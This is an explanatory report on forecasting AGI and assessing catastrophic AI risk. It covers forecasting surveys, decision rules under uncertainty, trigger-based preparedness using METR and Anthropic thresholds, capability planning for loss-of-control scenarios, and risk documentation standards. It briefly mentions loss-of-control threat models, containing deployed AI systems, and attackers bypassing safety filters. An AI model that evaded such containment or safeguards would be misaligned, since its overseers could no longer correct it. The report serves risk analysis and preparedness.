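Nobody has a track record in forecasting AGI, because no forecast of its arrival has yet been resolved in a way that everyone accepts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, cites an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines. In that analysis, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters have also tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the forecast, although the data on this are limited.

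Wording affects the answers a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The difference between the two questions can hardly explain a gap of 69 years. Even with a single definition, different framings can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues. This resembles the unpacking effect. An assessment that cites a survey's median should therefore always include the question that was asked.

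On extinction, the most elaborate exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments and had money at stake for persuading one another. Narayanan and Kapoor give the results for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
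| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI, so more months of argument would probably not have led to agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if anyone's estimates deserve more weight, it is the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have been more accurate than subject experts in other fields.

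In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-range questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of about 10% to the results that occurred, and the experts about 25%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Over all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

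This record weakens the case for preferring superforecasters on AI, but it doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right. If a superforecaster reached 0.38% by assuming a 50% chance of very capable AI by 2100, raising that chance to 100% would only double the estimate to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' median. Most of the remaining gap would come from what the groups expect very capable AI to do. Faster progress might also increase the risk from such AI by leaving less time to prepare, but we can't work out by how much from benchmark results.

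### Stronger and weaker inputs

Sarma and colleagues rate the evidence that people commonly use to forecast AGI.

| Input | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power does not guarantee more capability |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Direction in which AGI forecasts have moved | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters are not a neutral sample |
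| Scaling laws (regular links between computing power, data and performance) | Medium | They may fail if methods change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how quickly firms will adopt AI |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, and not how accurately it predicts AGI. Even on those terms, the rating for investment looks generous. Sarma and colleagues themselves observe that the companies spending most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, and that a company may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind a rival. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, which the human researchers then checked and revised, so its judgements may also be less independent of the AI companies than usual.)

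Benchmark scores are harder to interpret. MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, was supposed to stay difficult for years. But GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which the best models clustered near the top. Some of the rise may not reflect skill. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 could guess the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. These problems also affect any risk model that turns benchmark scores into probabilities.

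Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady rate, became a target that the whole industry planned around, which is partly why it held true. A forecast that AGI is close may attract money that brings it closer. A warning of catastrophe may lead to safeguards that prevent one, and the warning will then look wrong even though it was useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions, such as how the risk would change under a particular policy, which at least makes people's responses part of the forecast.

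The three inputs that they rate most highly also all concern how soon capable AI will arrive, so in the invented example these inputs mainly affect the first number, the 0.6 probability of automation. If automation were certain, the risk would rise from 1.35% to 2.25%. The other three steps depend on what AI systems will want, whether people can correct them and how bad the harm would be. Using the low and high values from the section on probability, those three steps alone can change the estimated risk by a factor of more than 3,000.

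## How to choose actions across several scenarios

An assessor whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand may still choose sensibly, because some decisions would be the same anywhere in that range.

Suppose a government is considering three policies on advanced AI. It can do nothing. It can monitor progress and prepare measures that start when a trigger (an observable event it has named in advance) occurs. Or it can strictly limit AI development now. These invented losses, in billions of dollars, cover harm from AI, the cost of the policy and any benefits the policy delays.

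| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Monitoring with triggers | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Strict limits | 40 | 30 | 30 |

### Expected loss, worst case and regret

An assessor who has probabilities can compare expected losses. Let slow, continued and rapid progress have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The expected loss from monitoring is then

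$$0.3 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 60 = 18.5.$$

Other rules work without probabilities. The worst-case rule is to choose the policy whose row has the smallest maximum loss. The regret rule is based on how much more a policy loses than the best policy for the same scenario, which is called its regret. If progress is rapid, strict limits lose 30 and monitoring loses 60, so monitoring has a regret of 30. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

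| Policy | Expected loss | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 50 | 200 | 170 |
| Monitoring with triggers | 18.5 | 60 | 30 |
| Strict limits | 33 | 40 | 40 |

The worst-case rule selects strict limits, while expected loss and regret both select monitoring. The worst-case rule would select strict limits even if rapid progress had a one-in-a-million chance. That rule makes sense mainly for a government that could survive a loss of 40 but not one of 60.

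A stranger flaw in the regret rule is that adding a policy it doesn't select can change its choice among the others. Suppose an official adds a fourth policy, closing every large data centre, with losses of 90, 80 and 5. None of the rules selects this policy, but it lowers the smallest loss under rapid progress from 30 to 5. The largest regret from monitoring rises to 55, while the largest regret from strict limits stays at 40, so the regret rule now selects strict limits.

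Expected loss avoids both problems, but it requires probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to averages also applies to it, because a cautious government may fear a small chance of a huge loss more than a small loss that is certain.

### How exact the probability has to be

Let $p$ be the probability of rapid progress, and keep slow and continued progress in the ratio 3 to 5. If progress is not rapid, monitoring loses $(3 \times 5 + 5 \times 10)/8 = 8.125$ on average and strict limits lose 33.75. The two policies have the same expected loss when

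$$8.125(1-p) + 60p = 33.75(1-p) + 30p,$$

which gives $p \approx 46\%$. Committee members who put rapid progress at 10%, 20% and 40% can therefore stop arguing about the number, because they should all choose monitoring. Doing nothing is the best policy only if rapid progress has a probability below about 3.4%, and even then only if slow progress is very likely.

If these scenarios matched the ones in the survey by Karger and colleagues, every group's average for rapid progress (12.6% to 18.1%) would favour monitoring. The section on getting a probability from a scenario also gives alternative figures of 15%, 35% and 50%, on the grounds that the survey was out of date. Those figures favour strict limits, by 31.5 to 34.25. The choice here depends on whether the survey is out of date, so the committee should spend its time on that question.

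The best choice can also change when an estimated loss crosses a threshold. The figure of 60 assumes that the government acts when a trigger occurs. If it ignores the trigger, it loses 200, the same as if it had done nothing. A government that ignores three triggers in ten loses 102 on average under rapid progress, and the threshold for strict limits falls from 46% to 26%. The choice can therefore depend as much on the government's record of keeping commitments as on any forecast of AI.

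### Robust decision making

In 2003, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND set out robust decision making, a method for problems where nobody can agree on the probabilities. Analysts start from a plan instead of a forecast. They simulate the plan in many futures, each with a different combination of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. Then they amend the plan and run it again, looking for a robust action, one that does acceptably well in many scenarios. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), similar thinking already shapes US defence planning and Dutch flood protection.

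In the invented example, suppose the loss from monitoring under rapid progress is 20, plus 10 for every month the government takes to respond to a trigger. The 60 in the table is then the loss for an average delay of four months. Analysts simulate many speeds of progress and lengths of delay, and count any loss above 100 as a failure. They find that failures occur only when progress is rapid and the delay is longer than eight months.

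They amend the plan so that parliament passes the emergency powers beforehand. This adds 2 to the loss in every scenario but cuts the delay to three months, so the losses become 7, 12 and 52. The plan no longer fails when officials are slow, but an analyst who looked only at the expected loss would miss this improvement, because that figure is still 18.5.

The simulation can vary only the factors the analysts thought to include. Analysts also tend to need probabilities in the end, because when an amendment helps in some futures and hurts in others, somebody has to judge which futures deserve more weight.

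### Plans with triggers

A plan with triggers postpones expensive decisions until there is better evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend matching the type of trigger to the type of policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, even before release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but governments have to start building benefit and retraining systems earlier because that takes years.

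Sarma and colleagues also gave two examples of triggers in early 2026. Planners who assume that advanced AI is far off should reconsider if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Public models had probably not met the software trigger by late November 2026, but they were close. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports. METR tested public models again in November, in a study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the result as about one work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.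 At that rate, public models would reach two weeks in March 2027. Unreleased models may already be there. Anthropic had three internal models better than any public one when METR investigated the company, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

Results inside companies are much less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that METR's measure badly overstates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. Unlike many of a researcher's own tasks, benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check. A trigger about "projects" sounds closer to a researcher's own tasks, but Sarma and colleagues don't specify which tasks count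 or how often the AI has to succeed.

Whether AI has met the research trigger depends on what "automated" means. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in September, OpenAI's agents logged 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. By that count agents did about 76% of the work ($3.1/4.1$), which meets the trigger. But an agent's workday may produce less than a person's, and researchers rarely had agents do high-level planning. By October the agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

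Agents have done worst at work that requires judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. METR also asked models to design new evaluations in its November tests, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

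Even so, a planner should treat the research trigger as met. It only starts a review of assumptions, which takes little effort, and METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed would justify a review anyway. An expensive response, such as stopping a training run, would need a better-defined trigger.

Anthropic has had the same difficulty with one of its own triggers. Rodriguez describes this threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's later estimate put the company right at the threshold, but with wide uncertainty. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as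 saying that the company seemed to have crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Reasonable people could read the evidence either way, and Anthropic was deciding whether to start a response that it would have to pay for itself.

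Triggers also have to come early enough. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every $d$ months, and a government needs $L$ months to respond, it has to start when AI reaches

$$h_{\text{trigger}} = h_{\text{danger}} \times 2^{-L/d}.$$

Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete four-week projects (160 working hours). If the length of the projects AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a government that needs a year to respond has to start when AI can complete projects of about 16 hours. METR's February estimate was 12 hours, but its confidence interval was too wide to show whether AI had already passed 16.

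Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic tripwires for related reasons. AI systems have passed professional exams and spread rapidly among consumers, but no single milestone like these changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. Sarma and colleagues therefore see indicators mainly as a way to organise regular assessments. That seems too cautious for fast-moving risks. A government can make the review automatic and let people decide what to do next, as long as it sets a deadline for the decision.

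### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

Governments usually rank threats and prepare for the ones at the top. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not allow for people spreading Covid-19 without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues use this example to argue for capability-based planning, in which a government works out what capabilities it would itself need in many different crises.

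A method published in August 2026 starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, its developers chose three yes-or-no axes and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For example, the axes for cyberattacks are whether someone intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval.

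They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing AI systems that are already in use. For every capability and scenario, a rater answers the following questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government manage it without specific preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help, and how much harm would it do to others?

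A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. It might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing severe harm, or only those that could stop a crisis outright.

So far this is a small pilot. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and one or two of its own members rated each. They found that governments would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. The gap between what was needed and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks.

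Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, its chance of having all 12 would be only $0.9^{12} \approx 28\%$. A government with most of the capabilities may therefore still be unable to respond.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. The exception was the rule that counts only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, more than any other capability. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with coordination because it costs little. A government can choose a lead institution for each type of crisis now and check that it has working contacts with AI companies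 and foreign regulators.

Their method avoids weighting scenarios by probability, but they concede that the choice of scenarios then has the effect of weighting them. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism, so the list of capabilities was also skewed towards terrorism. The AI library is skewed towards severe cases because the team preferred the more severe scenario when several fitted a combination.

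The team also checked its library against the UK government's five scenarios for 2030 and found that every crisis could occur in at least two of them. It therefore calls the resulting list of capabilities "no-regret". That goes too far, because preparation for a crisis that fits only two scenarios might be wasted in the other three.

### How much preparation is enough

A government that tries to prepare for every plausible scenario will never finish, because there are always more. As Sarma and colleagues argue, someone can defend almost any amount of precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, and the costs are easy to overlook. For example, rules that only large companies can afford to follow protect those companies from competition, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

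One reply is that many scenarios call for the same capabilities. In the pilot, nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in catastrophes that did not threaten humanity's survival. The existential scenarios added only four, all forms of containment. The list of capabilities to prepare may therefore grow much more slowly than the list of scenarios, although 13 are too few to be sure.

A government can also buy the cheap preparations first and delay the expensive ones until a trigger occurs. Mengesha and colleagues recommend looking for capabilities that are useful in many futures and for low-cost protection against the worst ones. But their method doesn't cover when to pay for the rest, a limitation they acknowledge.

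Precautions also have diminishing returns. Suppose rapid progress has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 200, and each precaution costs 4 and halves whatever loss remains. The first saves $0.2 \times 100 = 20$ on average, the second saves 10 and the third saves 5. A fourth would save only 2.5, so the government should stop at three. If the loss were a thousand times larger, it should buy 13. The possibility of a much worse catastrophe therefore justifies more preparation, but the increase should be much smaller than the increase in the loss.

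This last reply uses a probability. Without one, only the budget limits how much planners do. The objection is therefore strongest against planners who refuse to estimate likelihoods. They can still justify cheap steps, such as naming a lead agency, but they will struggle to defend strict limits on AI development to someone who thinks the money and the lost benefits matter more.

### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

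Scenario planning has been in use since the 1950s, but there is little evidence behind it. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, find that most of the literature explains how to run an exercise and asserts that it helps, but rarely tests this rigorously or consistently. Oliver (2023) calls the evidence that scenario work shapes organisations' strategies "tenuous". Planners also use scenarios to counter tunnel vision and anchoring (staying too close to the first idea), but Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that this works as mixed.

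The European Environment Agency gathered 52 studies that evaluate scenario planning, because there was little research on how it influences policy. The agency warns that even well-made scenarios can have no effect if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people or have no proper place in the organisation meant to use them.

The success of scenario exercises is hard to measure. Companies that run them may be better managed to begin with, the benefits can take years to appear, and a good decision can still turn out badly. A fairer test would be to give many teams the same decision, randomly assign half to a scenario exercise, and count how many weaknesses each team found in its own plan.

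There is better reason to think that scenarios produce ideas. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo says that the AI 2027 team had not been thinking about lie detectors until one of its war games, in which players had advanced AI design reliable ones. Negotiators could then ask each other's leaders whether they were keeping a treaty, which made agreements easier to trust. The president also used the detectors to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

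That is an anecdote from someone who believes in the method, and a striking idea may not lead to a better decision. But in some of Kokotajlo's workshops, people write a scenario in three hours and spend another hour reading each other's, and one useful idea is enough to justify four hours' work. A government that wants to base a national programme on scenarios should ask for stronger evidence than this.

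### When a scenario changes what it describes

Published scenarios, like forecasts, can affect the events they describe. Kokotajlo worries that AI companies will use AI 2027 in their pitches to investors and cite its account of a reckless race with China as a reason to cut corners on safety.

Kokotajlo has two defences. The first is that companies would find some other justification if AI 2027 did not exist, so it makes little difference to them. The second is that people need to know about the danger to avoid it, just as passengers should warn each other if their bus is heading for a cliff, even if the driver might respond by accelerating. The first defence assumes that scenarios have little influence, but the second assumes that they have a lot. Both could be true if companies have already made up their minds and the public hasn't. That is plausible, but it leaves out governments, some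 of which are undecided and could be persuaded to race.

A simple model shows how that could happen. Suppose two countries would both prefer to slow down together. Each values that outcome at 3, racing while the other slows down at 2, racing together at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. If a country thinks the other will slow down with probability $q$, slowing down is its better choice when

$$3q > 2q + (1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

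If a widely read scenario about an arms race lowers $q$ from 60% to 40% in both countries, both will race, and the scenario will seem to have been right. Only their expectations of each other will have changed, not what they want. A believable scenario about cooperation, or a reliable way to check whether the other side is keeping its promises, could have the opposite effect. The model doesn't apply to a country that would rather race whatever its rival does.

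Measurements of AI can have similar effects. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing for the best score on METR's chart of task lengths, and says they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve rising. They would presumably have spent much of that money without the chart, but a government that uses the chart as a trigger should expect companies to care about the result. A company looking for investors will want a high score, and one trying to avoid strict limits may prefer a low one.

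Kokotajlo wants people to write many more scenarios, so that readers stop treating one of them as the future. His team held a contest to encourage this and received about 15 entries, most of them poor. He especially wants AI company staff who expect things to go well to write down how they think that will happen, with dates.

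## What a written record of the assessment should contain

A written record lets people who took no part in an assessment find the reasoning behind a number, repeat the calculation, criticize it, and later score the number against what happened. A figure such as "1.35%" on its own gives them nothing to check. AI 2027 came with code and dated figures, so both its critics and its own authors could check it.

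Wisakanto and colleagues complain that people who evaluate AI systems often leave their assumptions out of the report. If one of those assumptions later proves false, nobody can tell which conclusions still hold.

The record described here has fifteen fields. No single source includes all of them, so the list draws on two forms for AI and on the standards of climate scientists, intelligence agencies and government analysts.

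### The fields and where they come from

The record should open with the question and the time frame. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to use one stated period, such as one year or five, for every probability. A reader who mistook the 1.35% in the invented example for a yearly risk would think the ten-year risk was about 13% ($1 - 0.9865^{10}$). Best Practice and Impact's *Quality Questions*, a checklist for UK government analysts, also has them state how they will know they have answered the question correctly, including how much uncertainty the user can accept. If a committee would make the same decision at 0.5% and at 5%, assessors don't need to spend months narrowing that range.

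The record should next state who will use the assessment, for which decision, and whether the scenario is a forecast, an exploration or a route to a target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies, and its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, requires analysts to address what matters to their readers. If the purpose is missing, people may quote the mass unemployment in the UK government's scenarios as a forecast.

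Wisakanto and colleagues want the record of causal steps to name the feature of the AI system that starts the sequence and the main events that follow. Without these steps, a reader can't tell where a safeguard could go. But Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that a list of steps can also mislead. Some causes, such as competition between companies or a small budget for the safety team, act on many steps at once, and an analyst who looks for one chain of events will miss them. The first version of the invented example, which gave 0.9%, missed such causes.

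ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument. Analysts must state any assumption that the argument depends on or that fills a gap in the information, and explain what follows if it is wrong. General Electric's estimate for a failed reactor shutdown assumed that backups fail independently, so it needed a statement of that assumption and of what would follow if it were wrong.

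The record should describe the quality of the evidence as well as its content. ODNI lists things to check in a source, including its age, its access to the facts and its motives. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a test in which attackers get past a safety filter 30% of the time. The assessor should record the test conditions, how closely they match the scenario, and how much weight the result deserves, rather than simply copying 0.3 into the chain. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the 0.3 was measured or guessed.

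The record should state likelihood and confidence on separate lines, because "low risk" could mean that people have studied the danger and found it improbable, or that nobody has looked. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) treats the two separately.

They also encourage authors to describe the extreme outcomes, which belong under severity. That part of the record can also include the severity levels of Wisakanto and colleagues and list each ending separately with its probability, so that the typical case doesn't hide the deadliest one.

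A sensitivity analysis shows how much the result changes when an assumption changes. Wisakanto and colleagues require one for critical assumptions, and Sarma and colleagues want one published for any model that shapes expectations about AI. Without it, critics may spend their time on a number that hardly affects the result.

Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Wisakanto and colleagues also start with separate estimates, have assessors compare their reasons where they differ widely, and then use the highest estimate that remains after this comparison. Using the highest estimate stops an optimistic majority from overriding a warning, but it biases results upwards. If five assessors are each independently as likely to guess too high as too low, the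 highest guess will be too high 97% of the time ($1 - 0.5^5$). It is better to record all five estimates in a field for dissent.

The record should disclose conflicts of interest, because teams that build AI have reasons to call its risks manageable. Murphy and Matthews (2026) point out in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that a higher rating may delay a release or require more spending on controls. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Sarma's team also discloses its use of language models and its funding, which came from RAND's operations and from philanthropic donors. With this information, readers can decide how far to discount the result.

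None of these sources includes a field for the decision itself. ODNI comes closest by requiring analysts to explain the implications of their findings, but it also forbids them to shape a judgement to suit a policy. That ban is a good reason for someone other than the analysts to record the decision, after the estimate is final. Without this record, later readers can't tell whether the assessment affected anything.

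The record should include a review date and the events that would trigger an earlier reassessment, so that people don't rely on it after the system has changed. ODNI wants analysts to name indicators that would change their judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest reassessing after a major model update, after someone discovers a new way to exploit the system, and at regular intervals. They also want a named person to be responsible for starting the next assessment, since otherwise everyone can assume someone else will do it.

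The last field is the version history. ODNI requires analysts to say whether a judgement differs from the previous one and whether new information or new reasoning caused the change. Without this explanation, readers can mistake a change of method for a change of mind, as some newspapers did in their reports on AI 2027.

### Scales for likelihood and confidence

The IPCC and ODNI both give fixed meanings to words for probability, but not the same meanings.

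| IPCC term | IPCC range | ODNI term | ODNI range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

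(ODNI also allows a second set of words, from "remote" to "nearly certain", and discourages analysts from mixing the two.)

A 60% chance is "likely" in an American intelligence report, which uses the scale of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. The IPCC's ranges are also nested, so anything it calls "very likely" is also "likely", whereas ODNI's ranges share only their endpoints.

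Neither scale suits rare disasters. The 1.35% probability in the invented example is "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale and "almost no chance" on the ODNI scale, which is a poor description of a danger with 147,000 expected deaths. The ODNI scale has no term for anything below 1%, and the IPCC scale uses the same term for 0.9% and one in a billion.

Wisakanto and colleagues have a better scale for this purpose. Their level 8 covers probabilities from 1 in 10 up to certainty, and level 7 covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Each lower level covers probabilities ten times smaller, down to level 1, which ends at 1 in 100 million. Probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion have no level, because level 0 begins at 1 in a trillion. The top level is useless for the first steps of most AI scenarios because it groups 15% with 95%.

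The simplest solution is to print the probability next to each likelihood term, because readers otherwise supply their own numbers. In a CIA survey, analysts most often took "highly likely" to mean 90%, while policymakers most often took it to mean 80%. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people may also interpret the same term differently when the consequences seem worse.

The IPCC has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Authors choose one by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high). Confidence in this sense is not a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean 90%. To prevent that confusion, ODNI bans putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is likely."

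Both systems have had problems in practice. ICD 203 did not define its confidence levels, and according to the National Intelligence University, agencies defined them inconsistently. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* reports similar criticism that IPCC authors applied their guidance unevenly and that its scales are hard to tell apart.

The most important conflict for AI is over what to do when the evidence is poor. Mastrandrea and colleagues generally reserve likelihoods for findings in which authors have high or very high confidence. If people barely understand the process, authors should describe only the evidence and agreement. Under that rule, the invented example would have no probability, only the description "limited evidence, low agreement". ODNI, by contrast, tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

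An AI assessor should follow ODNI and give an estimate even when confidence in it is low, since a committee will act on some estimate anyway. The assessor can record an estimate of 1.35% in one sentence and low confidence in the next. For conditional findings, though, the IPCC's rule of judging the certainty of the cause and of the effect separately is worth copying. For example, an assessor may have medium confidence that AI will do most AI research but very little confidence about what would follow.

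### The Aqua Book and reasoning transparency

*The AQuA Book* (2025), from the Government Analysis Function, is a guide to quality for UK government analysts. The first edition, HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book*, followed a review of government modelling by Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then head of the Treasury. That edition calls for analysis that is repeatable, independent, grounded in reality and objective, that deals openly with uncertainty, and that gives a robust answer to the original question.

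The guidance distinguishes verification, which checks whether the analysts did the calculation correctly, from validation, which checks whether it was the right calculation for the question. People often confuse the two. The 0.9% in the invented example passes verification, since $0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.009$, but fails validation because it treats two connected steps as independent. A reviewer who checks only the spreadsheet will approve it, so someone who knows the subject needs to check the assumptions separately.

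Luke Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives less formal guidance. He advises authors to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, to say which considerations matter most, and to state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support it has. For example, an author might say that one claim comes from careful study and another from a quick skim of a paper.

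The IPCC's evidence ratings describe how good the research is, while Muehlhauser asks authors to say how closely they examined it. An author who skimmed twenty excellent studies could honestly write "robust evidence" under the IPCC's system and "I have not looked closely" under Muehlhauser's. An AI risk record needs both kinds of information, because few assessors know computer security, economics and biology equally well.

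### The entry log

Wisakanto and colleagues turned their method into a spreadsheet, in which assessors keep a Risk Assessment Entry Log. It starts with ten facts about the assessment and the system:

- the date, the assessors and their roles, and the organisation
- the period that the probabilities cover
- a code for how deep the assessment goes
- the system's name and version, and how much access the assessors had to it
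- which other versions the results cover, from a single build to a whole product series
- assumptions about the system, such as whether it can use the internet and what safeguards it has

The entry on model access is easy to overlook, but it matters because a team that could only send questions to a model has much weaker grounds for saying the model lacks a dangerous skill than a team that could retrain it.

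Assessors then work through a list of AI capabilities, areas of knowledge and kinds of access, write scenarios for each, and document every scenario under eight headings. The right-hand column below shows the entry under each heading for the grid attack from the start of this report.

| What assessors record | Grid attack |
|---|---|
| Starting feature and main steps | The model writes convincing phishing messages, staff give up passwords, attackers reach the controls |
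| Assumptions and reasons for them | Existing filters miss the messages, because they look for older methods |
| Quality and relevance of evidence | Tests on office workers, none on grid engineers |
| Uncertainties and possible biases | Nobody knows how many criminals would try, and the team remembers one famous attack |
| Severity and likelihood levels | One of each for the outcome, with estimates for the steps |
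| Part of society affected | Critical infrastructure |
| Sensitivity | The harm depends mostly on how quickly engineers restore power |
| How the harm spreads or combines with other risks | Several companies use the same control system |

The spreadsheet calculates the risk levels and produces a dated copy of every scenario with the reasons for its ratings, a table that counts the scenarios at each combination of levels, and a report card. The report card shows the highest risk level in each group instead of the average, so that mild scenarios can't hide a severe one. A system with one level 7 scenario therefore gets the same headline level as a system with forty, so anyone comparing two systems should also look at the table of counts.

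Of the two AI forms, this one is much more useful for a risk assessor because it ties every rating to a scenario and a reason. But it has no separate lines for minority estimates, the assessors' financial interests or the decision. Wisakanto and colleagues also admit that two teams may reach different results, and that assessors may stick too closely to the form's examples. They had only begun testing the spreadsheet with users when they described it.

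### X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet for researchers to explain how a piece of research might affect existential risk, rather than to document a scenario assessment. Researchers can attach the completed sheet to their paper. It has 15 questions, seven with written answers and eight with boxes to tick.

The first eight items concern the effect on future AI systems. Researchers describe how the work is supposed to reduce existential risk, which hazards it affects directly, and which background factors it changes. They also describe a scenario in which the research could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life. If they can't, they answer a milder question: "what is a future scenario in which this research direction could be highly beneficial?" The four boxes cover possible weaknesses, such as fragile results or a method that companies would drop because it reduces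 performance.

Questions 9 to 14 address the risk that safety research also makes AI more capable. Researchers explain why their work helps safety more than it helps capabilities, then give a counterargument by describing one way it could bring the risks closer. The boxes cover warning signs, such as progress on planning or reasoning in general. Researchers can add anything else under the last question.

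Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) published one such sheet in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. They collected 6,707 questions from forecasting tournaments to test whether language models could predict events. The best model got 65% of the true-or-false questions right, against 92% for the combined human forecasts. Their one-sentence scenario is that better automated forecasts would help political leaders avoid moments that could start a large conflict.

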